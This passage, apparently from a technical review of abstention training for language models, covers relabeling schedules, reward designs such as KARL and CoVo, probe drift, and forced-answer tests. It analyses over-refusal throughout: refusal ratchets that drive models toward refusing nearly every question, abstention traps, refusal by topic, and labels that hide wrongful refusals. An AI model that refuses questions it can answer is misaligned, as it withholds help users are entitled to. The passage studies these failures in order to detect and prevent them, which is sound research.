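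A wrong consensus is also difficult to reverse. If a model gives the right answer with probability 0.3, at least one of 16 samples will be correct 99.7 percent of the time. If training lowers that probability to 0.001, the figure falls to 1.6 percent. Even if the developer later obtains an answer key, reinforcement learning will rarely have a correct answer to reward.

The starting model may still provide a usable signal. In the example, its agreement is still 80 percent on seven questions and 50 percent on three, which identifies the questions that the trained model gets wrong. This works only while the trained model gives the starting model's majority answers, so it would fail for a model that answers 0 to every question. It also requires keeping the starting model and sampling it for each new question.

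### Proposed repairs

Yang and colleagues' method, DistriTTRL, shrinks the training update for a question when its samples become too similar, meaning that the number of distinct answers is at most a tenth of the number of samples. With 32 samples, this means three distinct answers or fewer. The update's weight depends exponentially on the number of distinct answers. If another question in the batch has 20 distinct answers, a question with three gets a weight of at most about 0.00000004, so the method effectively stops training on the question with three.

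With this penalty, agreement rose more slowly and leveled off well below where it did under TTRL. The penalty only counts distinct answers, so it treats right and wrong consensus alike. Across five models, it added only 0.1 to 0.9 points to the average score, and the full method beat ordinary majority voting by 0.5 to 4.3 points. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy and the level of agreement, so their results don't show whether the remaining variation in agreement still predicts which answers are right.

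The full method also corrects for drift in the model's certainty. While Qwen3-8B trained on competition problems, its certainty scores rose until about step 100 and then stabilized. Yang and colleagues use scores from earlier steps to help weight the votes, so they must make old and new scores comparable. At each step they fit two bell curves to the scores, one for high-certainty answers and one for low, and find the midpoint between the two averages. If the midpoint has moved from 10 to 14, for example, they add 4 to the old scores.

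The same correction could move an abstention threshold from 11 to 15 without any labels, although Yang and colleagues don't use it that way. The correction wouldn't help if training had made the model as certain of its wrong answers as of its right ones.

Zhang and colleagues' reward, CoVo, scores the reasoning instead of counting final answers. At each step of a solution, it measures the probability the model assigns to each final answer its samples reached. *Consistency* is the share of steps at which the solution's own final answer is the most probable. *Volatility* is the position of the last step at which another answer was more probable, as a fraction of the solution's length. For example, if the steps of a ten-step solution are numbered from 0 to 9 and another answer is more probable at steps 0, 1 and 3, consistency is 0.7 and volatility is 0.3.

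Before training, these measures separated right from wrong answers well. On MMLU, consistency averaged 0.82 for correct answers and 0.24 for incorrect ones, while volatility averaged 0.31 for correct answers and 0.82 for incorrect ones. CoVo averages its reward over all the samples with the same final answer, so a minority answer can receive a higher reward than the majority answer. If the solutions ending in "Canberra" are more consistent than those ending in "Sydney", training can favor "Canberra" even though more samples end in "Sydney". CoVo also adds a bonus for less predictable reasoning to keep the samples varied.

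During training, CoVo's reward continued to identify correct answers more reliably than majority voting did. But its advantage in final accuracy was very small. On MATH-500, it beat majority voting by 0.2 to 0.4 points, or one or two questions out of 500.

The formula also doesn't penalize volatility as Zhang and colleagues describe. It represents each sample as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility, and the reward is the length of the average arrow. If three samples share an answer and each has a consistency of 0.7 and a volatility of 0.9, the arrows all point the same way and the reward is 0.7. It would also be 0.7 if their volatility were 0.1. Volatility lowers the reward only when it differs between samples in the group. A simpler version that subtracts volatility from consistency does penalize volatility directly, but the two models tested scored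 0.2 to 0.4 points lower on MATH-500 with it.

CoVo can't correct a question once all the samples agree, because it has no competing answer to compare. Zhang and colleagues set such questions aside because they think a model can learn little from them. A model whose samples all name the same wrong capital for Australia would therefore stay wrong.

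## When should labels and probes be renewed?

A *relabeling round* is one cycle of measuring the current model, assigning new labels and training again. Frequent rounds keep the labels close to what the model can do, but each round requires new graded answers, and repeating the process can introduce new errors. For instance, a developer who counts refusals as failures can gradually train a model to refuse almost everything.

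### The relabeling loop

The developer starts with questions that have reference answers and divides them into four sets: one for training the model, one for fitting the probe, one for checking the probe and one for the final test. Each round then has six steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each question outside the final test, and make the current model attempt an answer every time.
2. Grade every answer against the reference.
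3. Label a question "known" if its share of correct answers reaches the threshold, and "unknown" otherwise.
4. Run the fitting questions through the current model, and refit the probe to the new hidden states and labels.
5. Measure the probe's AUROC and calibration on the checking questions.
6. Train the model to answer the known training questions and to reply "I don't know" to the unknown ones, then return to step 1.

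Grading requires reference answers, and steps 3 to 5 depend on the grades. Step 6 also needs a correct answer for each known question, either the reference answer or one of the model's own correct samples. Only sampling answers and reading hidden states can be done without reference answers. If most questions lack one, the developer can run the loop on the questions that have one and use the probe to label the rest.

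The grader and the sampling settings should stay the same from round to round, or a change in measurement will look like a change in the model. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored one trained model with three judge models. The gap between the model's shares of correct and wrong answers ranged from 35.6 to 39.7 percentage points, depending on the judge.

The number of samples matters even more when a single correct answer is enough for a question to count as known. *REIN* (2026) uses this rule and notes that the result depends on the number of samples and the decoding settings. A question that a model answers correctly in 1 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of counting as known with 256 samples, but only an 8 percent chance with eight.

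### The refusal ratchet

Suppose a model refuses 40 percent of questions, and the developer relabels the questions without forcing the model to answer. If refusals count as failures, every refused question gets the label "unknown". Suppose also that each round of training makes the model wrongly refuse 10 percent of the questions it still answers. Refusals then rise to 46 percent after the first round, because 10 percent of the remaining 60 is 6. They reach 51.4 percent after the second round, 56.3 after the third and 79 after the tenth.

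The developer might not notice, because every refusal matches its label. Over-refusal measured against these labels would be zero in every round.

Forcing the model to answer during measurement keeps wrong refusals from accumulating across rounds. Suppose only 30 percent of the questions are really beyond the model, so 10 points of the original 40 are mistakes. When the model has to attempt that 10 percent, it gets them right, and the developer labels them "known" again. If training follows the new labels but again causes wrong refusals on 10 percent of the 70 percent that the model can answer, total refusals are 37 percent and stay there in later rounds.

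A developer can force an answer by forbidding refusal in the prompt or by starting the reply with "The answer is". For multiple-choice questions, the developer can also compare the probabilities of the answer letters. If the model still refuses, the developer should sample again or leave the question unlabeled. Forced answers correct only the labels, so the effects of training on the remaining refusals can still spread to similar questions.

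### What the schedules cost

The table compares five schedules for 10,000 questions, assuming ten answers per question at each measurement and five rounds or passes over the data.

| Schedule | Graded answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Label once | 100,000 | The labels describe only the starting model |
| Forecast changes by rehearsal | 200,000 | The rehearsal may not resemble the main training |
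| Relabel every round | 500,000 | Noise changes labels, and unforced refusals accumulate |
| Refit the probe after every update | No new ones with answer-level labels | Model-level labels still go out of date |
| Grade every fresh answer in reinforcement learning | 500,000 | The model may refuse everything or stop refusing |

Studies of supervised abstention training usually label their questions once. R-Tuning did this in 2023, and GeoDe, the method in *Purging the Gray Zone*, did it in 2026 with labels from a probe. CRaFT, the rehearsal method of Zhu and colleagues, measures the model twice but still fixes the labels before the main run. No supervised abstention study appears to have relabeled its questions every round, so the evidence for doing so is indirect.

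Refitting a probe after every model update can reuse the same labels, but it takes substantial computation. In the harmfulness experiments of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the labels never changed, but the model had to process all 1,500 stored responses again for each refit, or 75,000 responses over 50 updates. Fitting a fresh linear probe also took 5,000 optimization steps, two and a half times as many as updating the existing one. Fresh probes had no clear advantage, so updating the existing probe is the more efficient choice. The study compared refitting after every update with never refitting, so it doesn't show whether refitting after every fifth update would be enough.

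Reinforcement learning already requires the model to generate new answers, so the extra work is mainly grading them. Grading can still take a lot of compute. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge with 70 billion parameters to grade models with seven and eight billion.

### Grading fresh answers during training

KARL labels a question as known or unknown to the model each time it comes up in training, so the label never describes an older version of the model. The current model samples a group of answers, and the question counts as known if at least one is correct. For a known question, correct answers earn 1 point, while wrong answers and refusals lose 1. For an unknown question, refusals earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1.

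On Natural Questions, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KARL gave 42.7 percent correct and 16.7 percent wrong answers. R-Tuning, which fixes its labels before training, gave 24.8 percent correct and 18.4 percent wrong. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labeling schedule, because R-Tuning used supervised fine-tuning and KARL used reinforcement learning.

Another result suggests that fresh labels were not the main reason for KARL's success. KARL's full version has a first stage in which half of the questions earn 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Without that stage, the model answered 36.0 percent of questions correctly and 14.0 percent incorrectly. The results were similar, at 34.9 and 11.5 percent, with a simpler ternary reward that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The first stage therefore accounts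 for most of KARL's advantage in correct answers over the ternary reward.

KARL doesn't force the model to answer, so refusals could reinforce themselves within its groups. Suppose a model is right in 30 percent of its attempts at a question, and each group has eight samples. If the model always attempts an answer, all eight are wrong only 6 percent of the time. If it refuses 90 percent of the time, the group contains no correct answer 78 percent of the time, and KARL then rewards the refusals. KARL penalizes refusals in the other 22 percent of groups, so the model won't necessarily refuse more and more.

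Gao, Huang and colleagues describe a related *abstention trap* with the ternary reward. Early in training, many of the groups that include refusals contain no correct answers. Refusal then earns the highest reward in the group, so training makes it more common. With a batch size of 64, the model soon refused every question. Learning then stopped because the algorithm learns only from differences in reward within a group, and all the rewards were equal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such collapses mathematically and notes that several earlier studies had reported them as engineering problems.

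The trap doesn't always occur. Wei and colleagues used the same ternary reward to train a Llama model on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The model could consult retrieved documents, and it refused 24.0 percent of the test questions.

A model can also lose the ability to refuse. When Gao, Huang and colleagues rewarded only correct answers throughout the first stage of training, refusals disappeared. The second stage couldn't restore them, because the model no longer produced any refusals to reward.

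*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adds a correction for the overall refusal rate. It trains models that use a search tool, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A refusal initially earns 1 − p, where p is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. If p is 0.3, refusing earns 0.7, while answering earns 0.3 on average. If the model's actual chance rises to 0.6 but p stays at 0.3, refusing still earns more than answering, so an outdated p has the same effect as a stale label. The method also subtracts a penalty that depends on whether the batch contains too many or too few refusals. This can correct the overall rate, but it doesn't identify which questions have outdated estimates.

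### The closest test of fixed labels

None of these studies compares all five schedules with the same model, data and grading budget in its main results. Wei and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of fixed labels. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked the question unknown if every answer was wrong. They added these labels to the ternary reward. Refusing an unknown question earned 1 point, and any other response, even a correct answer, lost 1.

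The labels made the results slightly worse. On CRAG, the gap between the rates of correct and wrong answers fell from 37.2 to 32.7 points. Averaged over four datasets, correct answers fell from 44.4 to 42.1 percent, while wrong answers stayed at about 19 percent. Wei and colleagues suggest that the fixed labels did not reflect changes in the model's knowledge during training. The results fit that explanation, because outdated "unknown" labels would train the model to refuse questions it could now answer correctly.

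But adding the labels also raised the reward for refusing unknown questions from 0 to 1. In a separate experiment without labels, raising the reward for every refusal to 0.5 lowered the CRAG gap to 34.7 points. The higher reward could therefore explain some of the decline. A fairer test would keep the rewards the same and compare fixed labels with labels that the developer renews during training.

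Fixed labels were still better than giving the model no incentive to refuse. When the reward treated refusals and wrong answers alike, adding fixed labels raised the average gap from 4.5 to 11.7 points.

### Does repeated relabeling settle down?

A bank that considers a loan applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions like this one, which change the outcomes they are meant to predict. Relabeling has the same structure, because the labels change the model, which then determines the next labels.

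Let θ be the parameters after one round and D(θ) the distribution of data that they produce. Here, the data are questions with their newly measured labels. D is *ε-sensitive* if, for any two sets of parameters,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A small ε means a small change in the model has little effect on the next labels.

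Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single *stable point*, where retraining would return the same parameters, if three conditions hold:

- The loss is β-jointly smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as much as a parabola with curvature γ.
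- The sensitivity ε is less than γ/β.

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

A simple equation shows the same behavior. Let q(t) be the share of questions labeled unknown in round t, and suppose that

q(t+1) = a + b · q(t)

Here b measures how strongly one round's labels affect the next. If b is between −1 and 1, q converges to the balance point a/(1 − b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, q falls from 60 percent to 50, 45 and then 42.5 percent as it approaches 40. If b is 1.2, any distance from the balance point grows by a fifth each round until q reaches 0 or 1.

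The labels at a stable point match the model, but the model may still be bad. The refusal ratchet follows this equation with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, so its stable point is 0.1/0.1 = 1, or 100 percent refusal. A model that refuses every question gets the label "unknown" for every question, so retraining on those labels doesn't change its behavior.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. In one version, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, and the model predicts 0.5 + θ. Retraining converges to θ = 0.25, where the predicted and true probabilities are both 0.75. The average squared error is lower at θ = 1/3, even though the model then predicts 0.83 and the true probability is 0.77. The higher prediction makes the coin more predictable, which outweighs the inaccuracy. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, stable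 and optimal points are close together when ε is small.

### Which conditions fail for neural networks?

The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover training a language model. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, but a neural network's loss can have many. For example, swapping two units in a layer along with their weights leaves the outputs and the loss unchanged. A linear probe with a quadratic penalty on its weights does have a strongly convex loss, but the hidden states it takes as input come from a network whose loss isn't strongly convex.

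The sensitivity condition can fail too. If the threshold is 0.5, a tiny change in the model can raise a question's score from 0.49 to 0.51 and change its target from "I don't know" to an answer. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example in which the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, because no stable point exists. With thousands of questions, these changes may average out, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

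The basic theorem also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss, but fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes. Perdomo and colleagues prove a version for single gradient steps, but it still requires strong convexity and smoothness. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, confirms that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three conditions fails. Repeated relabeling might still converge in practice, but a developer has to measure whether it does.

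Later work suggests that the process is more stable when data respond only partly to the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), this partial response multiplies the factor εβ/γ by 1 − α, where α is 0 for data that respond fully. If the factor is 1.2 and α is 0.25, the new factor is 0.9 and the process converges. A developer might get a similar effect by including examples whose targets never change, such as answers to very easy questions.

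*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. In the equation for q, when b is −1.2, each round overcorrects the last and the swings grow. If each round uses the average of the last two values of q instead, the swings shrink. Averaging doesn't help when b is +1.2, because q then moves steadily in one direction. The method also has a drawback for abstention, since labels from earlier rounds may be stale.

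### When a probe creates its own labels

A developer can avoid grading new questions by letting the probe label them and then refitting the probe on those labels. These *pseudo-labels* contain no new evidence about correctness. If the targets are the probe's own probabilities, refitting changes nothing because every output already equals its target, so the gradient is zero.

Rounding the old probe's probabilities to 0 or 1 and using them as labels makes the refitted probe more confident. A question scored at 0.55 gets the label 1, so refitting tends to raise its score, whether or not the model knows the answer. The usual check, AUROC, doesn't reveal the problem if it is computed on the same labels, because the refitted probe can reproduce the old probe's boundary exactly and score 1.0 even if a fifth of the labels are wrong.

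Training the language model on these labels can strengthen the errors further. Suppose the probe wrongly labels the question about Australia's capital as unknown. Training the model to refuse that question may move the question's hidden state closer to those of other refused questions, and the next probe would classify it as unknown with more confidence. Keeping only high-confidence labels removes some mistakes, but not the ones the probe is confident about.

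*Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025) shows that repeated pseudo-labeling can work when training corrects for label errors. A language model first sorts texts into two groups, such as positive and negative social media posts. A classifier trains on these groups, relabels the whole collection and trains again. Over five iterations, this improved accuracy on three difficult datasets where self-correction by large language models did not.

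The correction uses the proportion of true positives in each group. If 80 percent of the "positive" group and 30 percent of the "negative" group are really positive, the average loss on true positives is

1.4 · (average loss on the "positive" group) − 0.4 · (average loss on the "negative" group)

The subtraction cancels the contribution of the true negatives in the first group. In one version of the method, Asano and colleagues estimated the required proportions from only 50 labeled examples.

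The formula assumes that mislabeled positives resemble other positives. A probe's errors probably violate this assumption, since the probe mislabels a known question when the question's hidden state looks like that of an unknown one. The experiments are also only indirect evidence for abstention, because they involved text classification, where the true labels never change. For correctness, it is safer to fit and check the probe only on graded answers, and to use its pseudo-labels only for training the language model.

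### Proposed triggers for renewal

Instead of relabeling on a fixed schedule, a developer could test a small sample regularly and renew only what has gone out of date. With 300 questions and ten forced answers to each, a test requires 3,000 graded answers, compared with 100,000 for relabeling 10,000 questions. The following triggers are proposals, and their numbers are starting points, not established standards:

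- *Reset the threshold* if the probe's AUROC is steady but its scores no longer match the share of correct answers.
- *Refit the probe* if its AUROC on held-out questions falls by more than about 0.05. With 150 known and 150 unknown questions, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a limit of 0.02 would often trigger a refit by chance.
- *Relabel the questions* if the share of labels that flip exceeds the share expected from noise by more than about 5 points.
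- *Relabel immediately* if refusals rise while forced-answer accuracy stays the same, since this is the pattern of a refusal ratchet.

The developer can estimate the noise by measuring the same model twice without training it in between. If a model has a 0.5 chance of answering a question correctly, two measurements with ten samples each and a threshold of 0.5 will produce different labels 47 percent of the time.

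A margin around the threshold would prevent many of these false changes. For example, a question's label could change from unknown to known only after seven or more correct answers in ten, and from known to unknown only after three or fewer. A question with a 0.5 chance of a correct answer would then change its label in 17 percent of measurements. But labels would stay out of date longer for questions with real but modest changes in accuracy.

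## How can one tell a broken signal from a model that has learned its limits?

A model that refuses more questions after training and gives fewer wrong answers may have learned what it doesn't know. The same results could also appear if it refuses almost at random, refuses whole topics, or has forgotten answers it used to give. A probe's AUROC can be high or low in several of these cases, so a developer needs other measurements. The most useful is the model's accuracy when it must answer every question.

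### Five outcomes with similar symptoms

- *Learned limits*: the model refuses mostly questions it would get wrong, and it has kept its knowledge.
- *Moved signal*: the hidden states still separate the questions the model can answer from those it can't, but a probe fitted before training reads them wrongly.
- *Decoupling*: the signal no longer tracks correctness, and refitting the probe doesn't restore it.
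- *Lost knowledge*: the model gets fewer questions right even when it must answer.
- *Refusal by topic or wording*: the model refuses certain kinds of question, such as anything about chemistry or anything with an unfamiliar name, whether or not it knows the answer.

The table shows what each outcome should look like. The training probe is the one the developer used for labels, rewards or the loss. The developer also fitted the held-out probe before training, but on different examples, and never used it to train the model. All AUROCs use new labels, made by forcing the trained model to answer.

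| Outcome | Training probe | Held-out probe | Fresh probe | Forced-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned limits | High | High | High | Unchanged overall, low on refused questions |
| Moved signal | Low, or high with the wrong threshold | Low if the hidden states moved generally, high if only the training probe's direction was affected | High | Unchanged overall |
| Decoupling | Near chance, often with high scores | Near chance | Near chance | May be unchanged |
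| Lost knowledge | May be high | May be high | May be high | Lower overall |
| Refusal by topic or wording | High across topics, possibly near chance within one | Same | Same | Unchanged overall, often high on refused questions |

These outcomes can occur together. A model can learn its limits while its hidden states rotate, which would break the frozen probes without making the refusals worse. None of the probes reliably detects lost knowledge, because AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks the questions. If a model forgets a quarter of its answers, a probe can still rank the questions the model gets right above those it gets wrong.

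### Forcing the model to answer

Suppose a starting model answers 600 of 1,000 open-ended questions correctly. Three models trained from it, A, B and C, each refuse 350 of the 1,000. The developer then forces each model to answer the questions it refused.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 650 questions it answers | 560 (86%) | 395 (61%) | 440 (68%) |
| Correct on the 350 it refuses, when forced | 60 (17%) | 205 (59%) | 10 (3%) |
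| Forced-answer accuracy on all 1,000 | 62% | 60% | 45% |

Model A has learned its limits. It would have got most of the refused questions wrong, and its overall accuracy is about the same as before training.

Model B refuses almost at random. It can answer 600 of the 1,000 questions, so 350 random refusals would include 210 of those on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. Its actual refusals include 205.

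Model C has lost knowledge and can now answer only 450 questions, a quarter fewer than before. It still looks good by the usual measures, since 97 percent of its refusals are justified and its accuracy on answered questions is higher than the original 60 percent. A developer who chose the model with the least over-refusal would choose C over A.

The prompt that forces an answer can affect accuracy. To check this, the developer can give the same prompt to the starting model, and can also use it with the trained model on the 650 questions that model answers willingly. If accuracy on those 650 drops, the prompt is causing some of the errors. In a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knew none of the 350 answers would still get about 88 right by guessing.

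To tell lost knowledge from damaged recall, the developer could sample many more answers to the questions the model no longer answers correctly, or ask the model to pick the right answer from a list. If either method produces the right answer for most of these questions, the training damaged recall more than knowledge.

### What the published results can show without it

When a study has no forced-answer test, the changes in the rates of correct and wrong answers give some indication. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports these rates for models trained first to refuse questions beyond their knowledge and then to refuse harmful requests. After training, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model's refusal rate on TriviaQA rose by 11.5 percentage points. Its wrong answers fell from 19.6 to 8.8 percent, while its correct answers fell only from 68.2 to 67.5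 percent, a pattern that looks like model A's.

An eight-billion-parameter Llama model did less well. Its refusal rate rose by 13.3 points, and its share of correct answers fell by 5.6 points. Had it refused at random, that share would have fallen by about 10 points, because 76 percent of the answers it gave before training were correct.

With the two kinds of training in the opposite order, the same Llama model's refusal rate rose 32.4 points from its level before training, and its share of correct answers fell 20.9 points. Refusing as many extra questions at random would have lowered that share by 24.6 points, so the model's refusals were only slightly better than random. Accuracy on school mathematics also fell, from 65.5 to 35.3 percent. The model may have lost ability, or it may have refused questions it could still answer, and only a forced-answer test would show which. Even the Gemma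 result is indirect, because the net changes could combine some questions that went from correct to refused with others that went from wrong to correct.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measures abstention separately on answerable and unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The benchmark has 700 answerable questions and 300 about features that were added to the players' documentation after the version that models can consult. Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to abstain, abstained on 89.3 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7 percent for the model it was built on. But it attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable questions, and it refused some that other models answered correctly.

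Other models' correct answers don't show whether Trust-Align could have answered the same questions if forced. Thakur and colleagues tested three abstention-tuned models and concluded that the tuning moved them along the existing trade-off between abstaining and answering without improving it. A model that had learned its limits better would abstain on more unanswerable questions without abstaining on as many answerable ones.

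### What a fresh probe may be reading

Fresh probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty after training against probes, but their results are harder to interpret after abstention training. The hidden state at the end of a question helps determine whether the reply begins with an answer or with "I don't know", so a fresh probe trained to separate known from unknown questions may only detect the decision to abstain.

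Suppose a probe detects only whether the model refuses, and gives every refused question one score and every answered question a higher one. With correctness labels from forced answers, and ties counted as half, its AUROC would be 0.83 for model A, 0.51 for B and 0.80 for C. The result for B would show that its refusals are uninformative, but the similar results for A and C would hardly distinguish a model that had learned its limits from one that had lost a quarter of its correct answers.

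The labels matter as much as the probe. If the developer doesn't make model B answer every question and instead labels each refusal "unknown", the AUROC rises from 0.51 to 0.79, even though the model's refusals are nearly random.

A better test measures the probe's AUROC separately on refused and answered questions. The refusal decision is the same for every question within a group, so the probe can't score well just by detecting refusal. If a fresh probe separates the 205 refused questions that model B can answer from the 145 it can't, the information survived training, but the model doesn't use it when deciding what to refuse.

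A developer can also read the hidden states while the model has to answer. But adding "The answer is" after a question doesn't change the hidden state at the question's last token, because these models compute each token's hidden state only from that token and earlier ones. So the developer has to read the probe at the added words or put the instruction to answer before the question.

### How much do refusals share?

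The analysis of knowledge and safety refusals gives the clearest evidence that this problem is real. It uses 213 sets of four similar prompts. One set asks how to find the phone number of a fictional character, a woman in the user's apartment building, the Library of Congress, and the apartment building's management office. A model should refuse the first prompt because no answer exists and the second because the answer is private. It should answer the other two, which are matched controls.

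The researchers trained a probe to separate the private or harmful prompts from their controls, then applied it to the fictional prompts and their controls. It was right 80 to 86 percent of the time across six models, while probes trained on the fictional prompts themselves reached 95 or 96 percent. The first probe was trained without any labels about knowledge, yet it achieved roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the others' improvement over chance. Probes trained on the fictional prompts and applied to the private or harmful ones were right only 58 to 63 percent of the time.

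*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* interprets this as a general decision to refuse, followed by a more specific reason in the last layers. When the researchers translated the final-layer directions into vocabulary, the direction shared by both kinds of refusal favored words such as "sorry". The direction for the difference between them separated words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Adding either refusal direction to the hidden states generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise have answered, although the effect was small in the Gemma model.

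The experiment can't show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from knowledge and how much from refusal. The researchers kept only sets in which all six models refused both prompts they should refuse and answered both controls, so a prompt in this data is unanswerable exactly when the models refuse it. The unanswerable prompts also concern invented or unverifiable things, which may be easier to recognize than real facts the model never learned. A dataset that could separate the two would include known questions that the model wrongly refuses and unknown ones that it wrongly answers.

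A second study, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026), computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, and found much less overlap. At the layers where the directions had the most effect, the directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests had a cosine of 0.19, compared with 0.70 to 0.79 in the other study at the layer with the greatest overlap. Random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.19 is well above chance, but each direction accounts for only about 4 percent of the other's squared length.

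Differences in models and layers may explain part of the gap. Prompt selection may matter too, because keeping only prompts that the models refuse puts the decision to refuse into both directions. A developer can test for the problem directly by applying a probe for harmful requests to known and unknown questions. If that probe separates the two almost as well as the fresh correctness probe does, the fresh probe's high AUROC is weak evidence that the model still represents which questions it can answer correctly.

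### Controls for topic and chance

A *text-only baseline* is a classifier that predicts the same labels from the words of the question, without the model's hidden states. It shows how much of a probe's success could come from recognizing the topic. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are about history, where the model is right 80 percent of the time, and half are about chemistry, where it is right 40 percent of the time. A classifier that detects only the topic has an AUROC of 0.71 across all the questions but 0.5 within each topic.

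A model could learn the same shortcut and refuse every chemistry question. Its accuracy on answered questions would rise from 60 to 80 percent, but it would refuse 200 questions it could have answered. A fresh probe should therefore beat the text-only baseline and also work within a single topic.

*Shuffled labels* test whether a probe has found anything at all. The developer assigns the labels to questions at random and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. If a probe has no relation to correctness, the standard error of its AUROC is

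√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of correct and incorrect test cases. With 100 of each, it is 0.041. If a developer tried 36 layers and the results were independent, the best would reach about 0.59 by chance. Neighboring layers are similar, so the real figure would be lower, and repeating the procedure with shuffled labels would measure it.

In the analysis of knowledge and safety refusals, a probe that separated all refusal prompts from all controls beat its shuffled-label baseline by about 0.45. A probe that separated the two kinds of refusal beat its shuffled-label baseline by only about 0.11. This suggests that the general refusal signal is much stronger than the signal for the cause of the refusal.

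Shuffling labels only within each topic addresses the topic problem because it keeps the link between labels and topics, which ordinary shuffling breaks. In the history and chemistry example, a probe that reads the topic would score about 0.71 on these shuffled labels, so the fresh probe would have to beat 0.71 instead of 0.5.

### New domains and different kinds of refusal

Abstention that works on the training questions may fail on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which abstention learned through instruction tuning generalized poorly across domains. A developer who trains on trivia should therefore repeat the forced-answer test on a subject such as medicine, and on reworded versions of the trivia questions. If the model's refusals depend on wording, it will refuse one version of a question and answer another.

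Tests in each new domain should include questions that the model can answer as well as ones it can't. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, a Qwen model trained with GeoDe refused 94.5 percent of questions about invented entities but only 67.6 percent of questions with false premises. This suggests that unfamiliar names are a strong cue for refusal. The percentages don't show whether the model would also refuse questions about real but unfamiliar names it knew something about, since a model that refused everything would score 100 percent.

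A model's accuracy doesn't show how well it abstains either. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason raised their accuracy but made them worse at abstaining. On questions that depend on events after training, more accurate models tended to be worse at abstaining.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a refusal before comparing models. Thakur and colleagues asked a Qwen model about copper horse armor, an item missing from the available documentation. The model replied that the item didn't exist and would therefore provide no protection. The researchers don't count such a *premise denial* as abstention, because the model had no way to verify that the item didn't exist. Without retrieved documents, turning on the models' reasoning mode significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models, mostly because they denied the premise instead. That finding changes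 if denials count as abstentions, so a model's apparent loss of caution can depend partly on how the grader classifies denials.

### Changing the hidden states directly

A high AUROC shows that a property can be read from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by changing the hidden states and observing the replies. Itai and colleagues computed each abstention direction from 64 pairs of questions that shared a template and differed mainly in the cause of abstention. To represent missing knowledge, for example, they replaced a real novel with a fictional one. They then added the direction to the hidden states or subtracted it.

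In some middle layers, adding a direction generally increased abstention and subtracting it reduced abstention. Random vectors had no effect. Directions from separately collected datasets had weaker effects than those from matched pairs, probably because they also captured other differences between the datasets. Most of these results come from one small model, and the test questions were built the same way as those used to find the directions.

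Subtracting the direction for harmful requests also affected how the model responded to questions it lacked the knowledge to answer. When asked who played an invented character in a film, the model said it didn't recall the character. After the intervention, it named an actress who doesn't exist. The intervention changed whether the model answered but didn't give it any new knowledge.

For a correctness signal, the developer would also need to grade the answers. Itai and colleagues didn't do this systematically, since their automated judge checked only for abstention. With graded answers, subtracting the refusal direction would work as another forced-answer test. Model B should start giving many correct answers to the questions it had refused, while A and C should mostly give wrong ones. The developer would also need to compare the results with those from a random vector of the same length,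 because a large change to the hidden states in any direction can damage the text. Interventions in the early layers of the Qwen model often produced broken or repetitive replies.

### Evaluation labels also go out of date

Even a careful test can give the wrong result if its labels describe the starting model. *Purging the Gray Zone* sorts test questions by whether the initial model answered them correctly, then counts what the trained model does with each group:

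| Initial model | Trained model correct | Trained model wrong | Trained model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ("known") | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ |
| Wrong ("unknown") | no entry | N₄ | N₅ |

The empty cell is for newly learned answers, where the initial model got a question wrong and the trained model gets it right. The published formulas don't count these answers. They measure answering with the recall N₁/(N₁ + N₂ + N₃) and the precision N₁/(N₁ + N₂ + N₄), and abstention with N₅/(N₄ + N₅) and N₅/(N₃ + N₅).

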